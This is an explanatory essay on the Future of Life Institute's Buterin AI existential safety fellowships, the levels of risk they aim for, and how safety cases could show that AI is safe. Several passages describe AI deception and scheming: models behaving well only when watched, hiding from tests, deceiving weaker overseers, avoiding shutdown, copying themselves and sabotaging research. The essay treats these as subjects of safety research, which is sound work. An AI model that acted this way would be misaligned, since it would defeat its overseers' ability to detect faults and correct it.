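# Reducing existential risk from AI to extremely low levels through technical research: the goal in the Buterin fellowship calls

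## What does the fellowship call ask researchers to achieve?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that tries to steer transformative technologies away from extreme large-scale risks. In September 2021 it opened applications for the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships, which pay PhD students and postdoctoral researchers to work on what FLI calls AI existential safety. FLI named the fellowships after Buterin, a programmer and cryptocurrency pioneer who made it a large unconditional gift that year. According to FLI's *Finances* page, Buterin is its largest donor by far and has no role in its decisions.

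The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Technical PhD Fellowships* provide tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. Its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page lists an $80,000 stipend and the same research fund for postdocs. In return, fellows must do research that fits FLI's definition of the field.

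That definition uses the idea of an existential catastrophe, which in FLI's words "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential". FLI gives human extinction as its example. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. A permanent loss of control over the future might, even if everyone survived. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe.

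### The two-part definition

The first part of the definition covers analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which types of research could minimise the risk. FLI gives two examples. A researcher could list technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce existential risk, or argue that somebody else's list is misguided. A researcher could also specify concrete properties of AI systems that make a catastrophe much more or less likely, and propose ways to measure them.

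The second part, which contains the goal, covers technical research that "could, if successful, assist humanity" in reducing the existential risk from "highly impactful AI technology" to "extremely low levels". Each of these phrases affects which projects qualify.

Under the words "could, if successful", a project qualifies by what its success would bring, however unlikely that success is. If *p* is the chance that a project succeeds and *d* is the drop in existential risk that would follow, the expected benefit is *p* × *d*, but FLI's wording concerns only *d*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the existential risk from AI over this century is 10%. A long shot with a 1% chance of working would, if it worked, remove nearly all of that risk, so its expected benefit is about 0.1 percentage points. A safer project with a 90% chance of working would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, for an expected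 benefit of 0.9 points. The safer project's expected benefit is nine times as large, yet the long shot clearly fits the definition, while the safer project fits only if its author can explain how it would combine with further work to push the risk far below 9%. FLI leaves reviewers to judge the projects' odds and choose between those that are eligible. When FLI announced its grants programme in June 2021, it argued that the greatest risks receive remarkably little funding for their importance, and a funder who believes that has reason to ask for work aimed at the whole problem.

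The phrase "assist humanity" makes the goal less demanding. The research only has to help humanity reduce the risk, so a fellow may contribute one part of a solution and leave the rest to other researchers, companies and governments. The phrase also doesn't commit FLI to the view that technical work is enough by itself. In 2024 FLI added a separate PhD fellowship on US-China AI governance, according to its *Grantmaking work* page. But a generous reader could take "assist" to cover almost any useful result in machine learning, so most of the limits have to come from FLI's examples and exclusions.

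FLI does not define "highly impactful AI". Its examples refer to "advanced" AI systems, which is no more precise, though the context suggests systems powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe. FLI also does not say what probability counts as "extremely low", or over what period. One chance in a million per year and one in a thousand per century could both count as extremely low, but the second is about ten times the first. The goal also concerns the risk from the technology as a whole, so a researcher who showed that one system was safe would still leave the risk from other developers' systems.

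### What counts and what does not

FLI's examples of technical research are more specific, and most come with a condition that ties the work to existential catastrophe. Interpretability research studies the internal computations by which a trained model reaches its outputs, and verification tries to establish that a system has some stated property. Both count to the extent that they help to analyse whether a system's future behaviour could cause an existential catastrophe in "a potentially different distribution of situations", meaning circumstances unlike those in which its developers trained and tested it. This condition is demanding because developers can observe a model on ordinary tasks but cannot safely test what it does when it first has a real chance to take control. They therefore need evidence from ordinary tasks that also holds in that situation.

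Research on AI systems' objectives qualifies if it helps ensure that the systems have no incentive to deceive human overseers or amass large amounts of resources. FLI calls such behaviour existentially risky. Overseers cannot correct faults that a system hides from them, and a system with many resources may be hard to shut down.

Formalisms (mathematical frameworks for describing advanced AI systems) count to the extent that the resulting analysis is relevant to predicting and mitigating existential catastrophes. For cybersecurity, FLI asks only that the research address threats to the integrity of advanced AI technology, and applicants have to explain the connection to catastrophe themselves. They could argue, for example, that an intruder who tampered with a very powerful system might use it for purposes its developers never intended. In the definition's last example, which draws on the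 analysis described in its first part, fellows may solve problems that such analysis has identified as important, or build benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that make it easier for other AI researchers to work on them.

FLI does not automatically count research that mitigates non-existential harms, such as collisions between autonomous vehicles or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending. It also does not automatically count work that makes AI systems more competent in general, such as improving generative models. Either kind qualifies if researchers carry it out as part of a coherent plan for generalising it and applying it to minimise existential risk.

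Two invented proposals illustrate what kind of research qualifies. In the first, a student trains language models to behave well when they detect that someone is watching and badly otherwise. The student then looks for a trace of this in the models' internal activity and checks whether the same trace reveals deception in models that other people trained. If this worked, overseers could catch a deceptive system before it acted. The proposal qualifies because it deals with a behaviour on FLI's list and with situations outside the training range, even if most experts would expect it to fail.

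In the second proposal, a student builds a tool that finds racial bias in software for predicting reoffending. This proposal fails because even complete success would leave the existential risk from AI about where it was, though the tool might spare many people unjust treatment. The proposal could qualify if it included a credible plan for extending the tool to find unintended objectives in far more capable systems. Reviewers must decide how credible the plan has to be, since FLI does not explain what makes a plan "coherent", and applicants can easily add a closing paragraph about existential risk to almost any proposal.

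FLI can check this in the applicant's research statement. According to Granted AI's *FLI AI Safety Grants*, a funding database's copy of the 2025 call, applicants have at most three pages to give a technical specification of the research and discuss why it would reduce the existential risk of advanced AI. Shortlisted applicants then have an interview. Fellows submit a progress report of about one page each summer to show that they are still eligible. FLI never asks anyone to estimate how much risk the work has removed.

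### Changes since 2021

FLI has barely changed the definition since the fellowships began. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, summarized it more loosely for general readers as research into how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and research to reduce the risk. The fuller notices that autumn did include the goal of "extremely low levels". Chen and Jin, two fellows from the first class, repeated that goal in FLI's current wording when they advertised the next round in 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) lacks only one sentence of the current text, in which FLI calls work on non-existential harms valuable but "simply outside the scope of this fellowship".

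The terms have changed more. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, posted its *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* on 23 September 2021. The announcement said the PhD fellowship was for people starting in 2022, not for existing students. By early October, FLI had opened it to existing students who would otherwise have no funding for this kind of research.

### The fellows and their work

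The first round drew almost 100 applications from 18 countries, according to Gilgallon (2021) in *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*. An outside panel of 25 academics chose eight PhD fellows and one postdoc. Jones (2022) introduced them and their subjects in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*. Several worked on robustness, meaning whether a system keeps behaving properly when given unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Stephen Casper, at MIT, studied interpretable and robust AI. The postdoc, Nisan Stiennon, worked at Berkeley on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to pursue goals.

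FLI now lists 17 PhD fellows and 4 postdoctoral fellows, a small number for so large a goal. Nine of the 21 were in that first class, and no later class on the lists has more than four.

The Future of Life Institute also lists fifteen papers by PhD fellows and their collaborators. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is probably the most relevant to the goal. Casper worked on it with two other fellows, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, and developers have relied on it heavily to make language models behave as intended. Separating the method's fixable faults from its deeper limits fits the first part of FLI's definition well because it helps others decide which problems to work on, though it does not itself lower the risk.

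Casper and colleagues' *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) is about red teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model produce harmful output. Red teaming can expose a fault, which developers can then try to repair. A failed search is much weaker evidence that no fault exists, because it may have missed the harmful input. A claim of extremely low risk would need that kind of negative finding.

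Eleven of the fifteen papers come from the Jinesis AI Lab of Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow who is now an assistant professor in Toronto. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) examines whether a simulated society of language-model agents can learn to cooperate sustainably, which has some relevance to a world where many AI agents act together. Another paper uses language processing to study how content moderation differs between countries. It looks much more like the societal research that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) admits only as part of a larger plan, although the heading on FLI's page presents these as the lab's safety papers and doesn't indicate which of them the fellowship funded. FLI has no results to show yet from the postdoctoral fellows.

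The listed papers mostly diagnose problems in existing models or survey the field, and that work is still far from a method that would make the risk extremely low. This isn't a failure by FLI's own standard, which depends on what a line of research could eventually achieve. Five years is also a short time to judge people who began as doctoral students.

### The requirement of an academic host

Every fellow must have a place at a university. PhD students receive funding only if they are admitted to a doctoral programme and an adviser confirms support for their AI existential safety research. Students with several advisers normally need confirmation from all of them, and those who change adviser need a new confirmation. Postdocs must find a mentor who commits in writing, according to Harvard University's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*.

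Some people in the alignment field, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, think the call steers fellows away from the problems that matter most. They argue that no journal, conference or department can yet recognise progress on the core difficulties of aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, so a student who needs publications and a supervisor's approval will drift towards questions that academics already know how to assess. Advisers also have a motive to promise support they may not give. The Future of Life Institute advertises "free students & postdocs" to faculty who join its AI Existential Safety Community. Requiring a technical specification also suits well-defined projects, because the most exploratory work starts without one.

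The requirement still has considerable advantages. A supervisor's reputation depends partly on the student's success, so a beginner gets a mentor with some reason to help. If the supervisor later wants other work done, the student can point to the written promise. Publishing exposes mistakes and carries ideas to the wider machine-learning community, whose members build the systems in question. Stiennon's fellowship in agent foundations shows that a university can host quite abstract research. The list of papers includes many conference papers on the behaviour of present-day language models, which fits the critics' prediction, but most of the list comes from one productive lab, and nobody has compared these fellows with similar researchers funded outside universities. The critics' worry seems strongest for students whose ideas are too unformed to specify and who have no sympathetic professor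 nearby.

### The employment pledge and the pause

FLI now requires fellows to acknowledge its assessment that moving from the fellowship to a company that is racing to build AGI or superintelligence, and is not pushing for strong binding regulation, is a net negative for humanity, even if the job is on a safety team. Fellows also agree to donate half of their gross pay, including stock options and bonuses, to a mutually acceptable charity if they take such a job within two years of finishing. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. The 2025 call included this pledge, but the autumn 2023 call, as mmfli presented it in *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, did not mention one.

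FLI's stated aim is a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. But the pledge also discourages fellows from taking their methods to the companies that may need them to make their systems safe. Whether the pledge does more good than harm depends on how much a safety researcher can change from inside such a company, and on whether their presence helps the company race to develop AI.

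The latest calls closed on 21 November 2025 for PhD students and on 5 January 2026 for postdocs, and the class of 2026 has three PhD fellows. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took no applications in autumn 2026. Its *Fellowships* page describes this as a pause to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, and gives no date for a decision.

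## How low is extremely low, and could anyone show it?

A researcher who takes the goal of "extremely low levels" literally needs to know how large the risk is now and how small it has to become. FLI gives neither figure. Other people have estimated the present risk, and engineers and physicists have proposed limits for other dangers, but both the estimates and the limits vary enormously. Even with an agreed target, someone would have to show that the risk was below it.

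### Current estimates

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the medians are 1%, 5% and 10%.

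These are not estimates of existential risk, which might be much lower because humanity could recover from such a loss. But the survey leaves out cases where humanity permanently loses control and few people die.

Individual estimates vary far more. In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed several people's "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe of this kind. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20% and adds that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. The list gives no time period for these figures, and some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

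Some researchers think the risk is already very small. Axios reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, told people to treat any figure as a guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If he is right, the goal may be nearly met, and the remaining work is mostly to confirm it. But a risk can be far smaller than that of nuclear war and still be much larger than one in a million.

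### Limits from other fields

Many regulators set risk thresholds, levels of estimated risk above which an activity is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

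Neither industry had extinction in mind. The best-known limit on the risk of extinction comes from the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* traces this limit to the novelist Pearl Buck, who in 1959 recalled a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. By her account, Compton would have stopped if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Compton lived for three more years and never disputed this. But Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, insisted in 1976 that there had never been any such probability because ignition was impossible.

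*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by physicist and FLI co-founder Max Tegmark and others, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. The paper gives Compton's figure as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's, and describes the story as apocryphal. The constant is a probability to estimate and sets no limit, but Tegmark and his co-authors want policymakers to use it as Compton used his figure.

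They also tried to measure how often oversight fails, using games in which weaker language models oversee stronger ones that try to deceive them. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91%. For a gap of that size, they estimated that oversight would succeed least often in a wargame, at 9.4%, and most often in a debate game, at 51.7%, where random guessing would score 50%. The games are simple and the models are instructed to deceive, so the failure rates shouldn't be taken as the real Compton constant, but they are far higher than one in a million.

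Another possible standard is the natural risk of a very large asteroid impact, which experts put at about one in a billion per year, according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). Under this standard, AI could add no more danger than those asteroids do. One advantage is that nobody chose the number to suit an industry, although people tolerate the asteroid risk partly because they cannot simply opt out of it.

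### Why extinction may need a stricter limit

Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, roughly 27 million times as many as a crash that kills 300. A risk limit strict enough for a crash could therefore be far too lax for extinction. The physicist Adrian Kent made a similar argument about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the earth. AI Impacts recounts that one group of physicists had calculated that the risk was at most two in 100 million and thought that safe. Kent multiplied that figure by the world's population and got 120 expected deaths. He pointed out that no authority would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people.

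Kent started from the limits that regulators set for radiation and proposed that the acceptable risk of extinction was at most 10⁻¹⁵ (one in a quadrillion) per year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count too.

Recovery matters as well as the number of deaths. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers fixed the cause, but nobody could do that after an extinction.

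The main argument for a looser limit is that the activity may bring large benefits or prevent another disaster. Compton accepted some risk because he feared a Nazi victory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he might accept as much as a 2% risk from AI if it would answer humanity's greatest questions. A 2% risk to eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths, so the benefits would have to be extraordinary. Most of the people bearing the risk would also have had no say. Kent's limits, by contrast, are too strict. No evidence could show that a new technology's risk is below 10⁻²², so in practice his stricter limit would forbid anything with a conceivable route to extinction.

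A regulator can also set no fixed limit and instead require that a risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator must then keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would far exceed its benefit. This can be stricter than a fixed limit, which lets the operator stop once the risk is below it, even if another cheap measure is available. But ALARP can also permit a high risk. Suppose a developer has done everything affordable and a 3% chance of catastrophe remains. The developer could argue that 3% is as low as is practicable, while any of the fixed limits above would forbid the project. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on whether waiting, or not building the system at all, counts as a practicable measure. FLI's goal is a level of risk rather than a degree of effort, so ALARP alone would not meet it.

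### The period and the number of developers

If the yearly risk is a constant *r*, the risk over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵀ. A yearly risk of one in 1,000 comes to about 9.5% over a century, and a yearly risk of one in a million comes to about 0.01%. To keep the total for the century to one in a million, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 100 million.

The expert medians for rapid progress are close to the first of these cases. Read as a single forecast, they imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1% in the second half of the century. Reaching one in a million per year would therefore require cutting the risk by a factor of a thousand or more.

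The Compton constant works the same way if humanity has to keep control of one new system after another. With one such test a year and a 1% chance of permanent failure each time, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 69 years. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* concludes that wise policy could reduce both the number of tests and the chance of failing each one.

The yearly risk will probably vary. It may be concentrated in the few years when the first systems able to take control appear, in which case an average over a century would understate the risk in those years. A useful target has to cover that period separately.

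The target also has to cover every developer. Suppose that humanity accepts a total risk of one in 1,000 over a century, and that ten developers each release two frontier models a year. Divided equally among the resulting 2,000 models, that allows each a risk of one in two million. A single model with a 1% risk would exceed the total by a factor of ten, however careful the other developers are. Adding the risks this way is too pessimistic if the models share a flaw that would make them all fail in the same circumstances, because their risks then overlap. It could also be too optimistic, since models that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

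### What clean tests can show

The most direct evidence for a low failure rate is a long record without failures. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. A thousand tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3%, and lowering the bound to one in a million requires about three million.

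Language models answer billions of queries a day, so testing one on three million prompts is feasible. But even at a failure rate of one per million prompts, the model could still fail a thousand times in every billion queries. That may be tolerable if each failure causes minor harm, but if a single failure could be catastrophic, the tester would need billions of tests without a failure.

The tests must also resemble a real opportunity to seize control, but nobody can run repeated trials of one, because a single failure could itself be the catastrophe. Testers can simulate the opportunity, but a system that detects the simulation may behave well during the tests and differently afterwards. Three million runs of one model are not fully independent either, because every run uses the same trained network and may share the same hidden fault. When the developer replaces the model, much of the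 test record no longer applies.

Even ordinary use can differ from the tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) warns that inputs that are very rare in training can become much more common when conditions change, especially if an attacker chooses them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, whose lead author, Erik Jones, is a Buterin fellow. For each query, they estimated an "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows a particular bad behaviour. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will usually look safe if a tester tries it once, but it is much more dangerous than one that does so once in a billion.

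The team then looked at how quickly the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample rose. Extreme value theory suggests that, after a suitable transformation, the top of the distribution lies close to a straight line. The team could extend this line to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger sample.

They tested the method on queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed very badly. About a third were too low and so understated the risk. In a separate test, they gave the model multiple-choice questions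 in which it could choose to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast of its highest probability of choosing the bad option was off by an average of only five percentage points.

This is real progress, because developers can use the method to anticipate a failure before it occurs. But the results are still far from evidence that existential risk is extremely low. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand, and most of their misuse tests tracked one specific harmful answer or keyword, not every harmful answer the model could give. They also assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the sample. FLI's definition requires knowledge about a different distribution of situations, which is the hardest part and which the method doesn't address.

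Later work has not removed the difficulty. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulations of deployment can estimate how common a behaviour is, but they lose resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. Searching for the worst failures instead may show researchers where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is in normal use.

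### The chance that the argument is wrong

The Manhattan Project scientists could not run trials either, so they relied on theory and calculation. AI researchers might do the same, but they would then face a problem that Ord and colleagues described in 2008. An expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The total risk is

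P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a safety argument gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 10%. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is mistaken contributes 0.01 × 0.10, or one in 1,000. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the calculated risk to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

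Ord and colleagues use a milder example, with a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total risk is still just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk.

A 1% chance of a serious mistake is a plausible assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher. A mathematical proof can largely remove mistakes in the calculation, but not mistakes in the model of the particular system or in the underlying theory.

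If a risk is estimated at one in a billion, the possibility of error raises the total, because the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. The objection that uncertainty could just as easily mean a lower risk works for an estimate of 50%, which has as much room below it as above.

A more hopeful reply is to find a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, both are wrong only once in 10,000 cases. If the risk is 10% when both are wrong, the second argument lowers the total from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. A third independent argument would lower it to about one in 10 million. This is the most promising route to a very small figure, but the arguments must be independent. If all three assume that the developers can detect deception, and that assumption has a 0.5% chance of being false, the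 total stays near one in 2,000 however many arguments share it.

Small doubts also add up in a long argument. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in a conclusion requires even higher confidence in each claim it depends on. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them hold is only about 82%.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough for such a number to describe the total risk. Physicists could at least draw on well-tested theories and billions of years of natural cosmic-ray collisions, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a trained network will behave.

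### The missing numbers in company policies

With estimates this unreliable, a strict numerical rule could do harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that it may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They still recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept and use that figure to help decide which model capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, partly because a company without a limit set in advance can easily persuade itself that whatever risk it faces is acceptable.

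*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies in which 12 companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. None of the companies expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

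The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assessed nine companies and found no public plan with quantitative bounds on the risk that the company fails to control or align its systems. The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and urges OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

FLI's fellowship call gives no figure of its own. This difference is partly excusable, because a company has to decide whether to release a particular system, while a fellow may be working on a method that nobody will use for years. But applicants have to explain how a project could help bring the risk to extremely low levels, and a plan good enough for one in 1,000 per century may be hopeless for one in a million.

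## What kind of argument could show that a powerful AI is safe enough?

Tests alone cannot show that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, so a developer making that claim has to combine several kinds of evidence into an argument. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Since 2024, AI researchers have been working out what a safety case for a frontier model would look like.

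### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a claim, a context, an argument and evidence. The claim is usually that the system is safe enough, which in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) means that it "does not pose unacceptable risk", so someone must first choose a risk threshold. The context covers who will use the system, for what, for how long and with which safeguards. The argument connects the evidence to the claim.

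A model that fails all 500 tasks in a test of hacking skill might still be able to break into a power grid. To show that it can't, the developer has to argue that a model able to attack the grid would have passed some of these tasks, and that this model performed as well as it could.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure for dividing a large claim into manageable ones. Developers start by describing everything they want to deploy, including the monitoring software and the human reviewers. They replace the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of specific outcomes to rule out, and justify their assumptions about the deployment setting. Then they assess what each part of the system could do alone and what the parts could do together.

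Take the claim that a model will not cause an existential catastrophe while a company's staff use it for research over the next six months. It could be divided like this:

- Nobody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), and the model does not copy them to an outside computer.
- Nobody uses the model to make a weapon that could kill most of humanity.
- The model does not sabotage the research that the company relies on to keep later models safe.
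- Many copies of the model do not together cause a disaster that no single copy could.
- No other route from this use to an existential catastrophe is likely enough to matter.

Each of these sub-claims divides into smaller ones. The claim about the weights, for instance, needs one argument about burglars and hackers and another about the model itself. Developers also have to divide the acceptable total risk among the five sub-claims, as they would among separate models. The last sub-claim is the hardest to support because it concerns routes that nobody has thought of.

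Clymer and colleagues consider smaller disasters, counting thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe. Their example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe is 0.1% for one deployment, and they recommend much lower limits for more extreme outcomes.

### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A red team lists ways the system or its users might cause one, and designs "proxy tasks" that any system able to cause one in those ways could also do. Developers train the model on these tasks and check that it still fails. This is the most practical argument for a weak model, but its conclusion eventually becomes false as models grow more capable. Users can also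 make a model more capable after the tests by connecting it to better software.

A control argument is that an AI system could cause a catastrophe if unrestricted, but containment would stop it even if it tried its best to cause one. This becomes harder to show as systems get better at finding gaps that the red team missed.

In a trustworthiness argument, developers claim that the system could cause great harm but reliably won't. This doesn't depend on the system being weak, so the argument could in principle still hold however capable the system became. Again, it is hard to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in new circumstances and on rare inputs. Developers could argue that only a system deliberately waiting for an opportunity would cause a catastrophe, and that their system isn't waiting for one. Or they could try to tell from its internal activity whether it represents its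 own actions as harmful. Clymer and colleagues expect both approaches to need fundamental research advances.

A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that another system is safe. The advisers must assess safety at least as well as human experts and report their conclusions honestly. This may be the only option once systems are too complex for people to assess, but someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy. An undetected fault in the advisers could affect the assessment of every system they approve.

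Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on arguments from inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness and finally on deference. They rated sixteen example arguments for how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

### Trustworthiness through debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has worked out one trustworthiness argument in detail. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent could sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. Human supervisors can't just reward correct answers during training, because they often can't tell which answers are correct.

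In debate training, two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judges, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognise it when the opposing system points it out. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge who can do only a feasible amount of checking can settle questions whose answers would take exponentially long to verify directly. It is still unclear whether debate works for real debaters, which have limited computing power.

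In the first of the strategy's four steps, developers choose a setting in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. In one such setting, a copy of the model answers questions but cannot run code. In another, a copy works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

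Next they train the model by debate. Buhl and colleagues have in mind a version with a "prover", which breaks its answer into smaller claims, and an "estimator", which assigns a probability to each. This version is meant to handle obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater could find with any realistic amount of computing. In older versions of debate, a dishonest system could use such an argument to force a draw.

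The developers also need an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model has not avoided highly rewarded strategies during training. For example, a model might avoid using a good counterargument so that training never reinforces it. Finally, the developers keep training the model while it is in use, so that it stays honest as the questions change.

The safety case then rests on four claims:

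1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. Debaters that play this way give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. With continued training, the error rate during use stays below some limit *ε*.
4. At an error rate of *ε*, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The setting matters so much because of the mathematics behind the last two claims. Let *ρ* be the largest loss one decision can cause and *k* the delay before the model is retrained. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a fully aligned system, could be kept to the order of *ρk*√*T*. A hundred times as many decisions would raise this limit only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision would fall. But if one decision could end humanity, *ρ* is enormous and there are no later decisions over which to average the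 loss. A limit on the error rate has the same weakness. A limit of 1% on 10,000 answers allows 100 bad ones, which could include the most important answers.

Three assumptions remain unproved. The first is a robust exploration guarantee, which nobody knows how to get. One idea is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly drops, it probably hadn't been holding back. The second is that the new debate format can prevent obfuscated arguments without becoming useless. It needs the reasoning to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the result. Where the reasoning is unstable, the system gives no answer, which is safe but not much help if it happens often. The third is that the human judgements used in training reward correct answers reliably enough. In experiments with people and language models, debate has helped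 judges when the debaters have information that the judges lack, but not so far when debaters and judges know about the same amount.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody could make a strong case this way with current techniques. They suggest combining this approach with independent arguments, such as tests that tempt the model to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. They also discuss how to extend it to high-stakes settings, where stronger exploration guarantees might help find the circumstances in which a model would behave badly.

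For now, the sketch is more useful as a research plan. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how Pfau's team breaks a broad safety claim into sub-problems that different people can work on in parallel, some by proof and some by experiment. A doctoral student could reasonably take on one of these and use the sketch to explain how it fits into a larger plan, as FLI's call asks applicants to do.

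### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious route, in which every system comes with a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof that it is safe or a proved upper bound on the probability of harm. Such a guarantee requires three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. It must cover every future effect relevant to safety, and where possible it should cautiously allow for more than will really happen. The safety specification defines precisely what must or must not occur. The verifier checks the system against both and produces the guarantee.

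For an AI that operates the gates of a dam, the specification could be that the water never rises above a certain level. The world model could allow any inflow up to twice the largest on record, without having to predict the weather, and the verifier would prove that the gates keep the water low enough in every such case. The proof would cover even unforeseen floods within that range.

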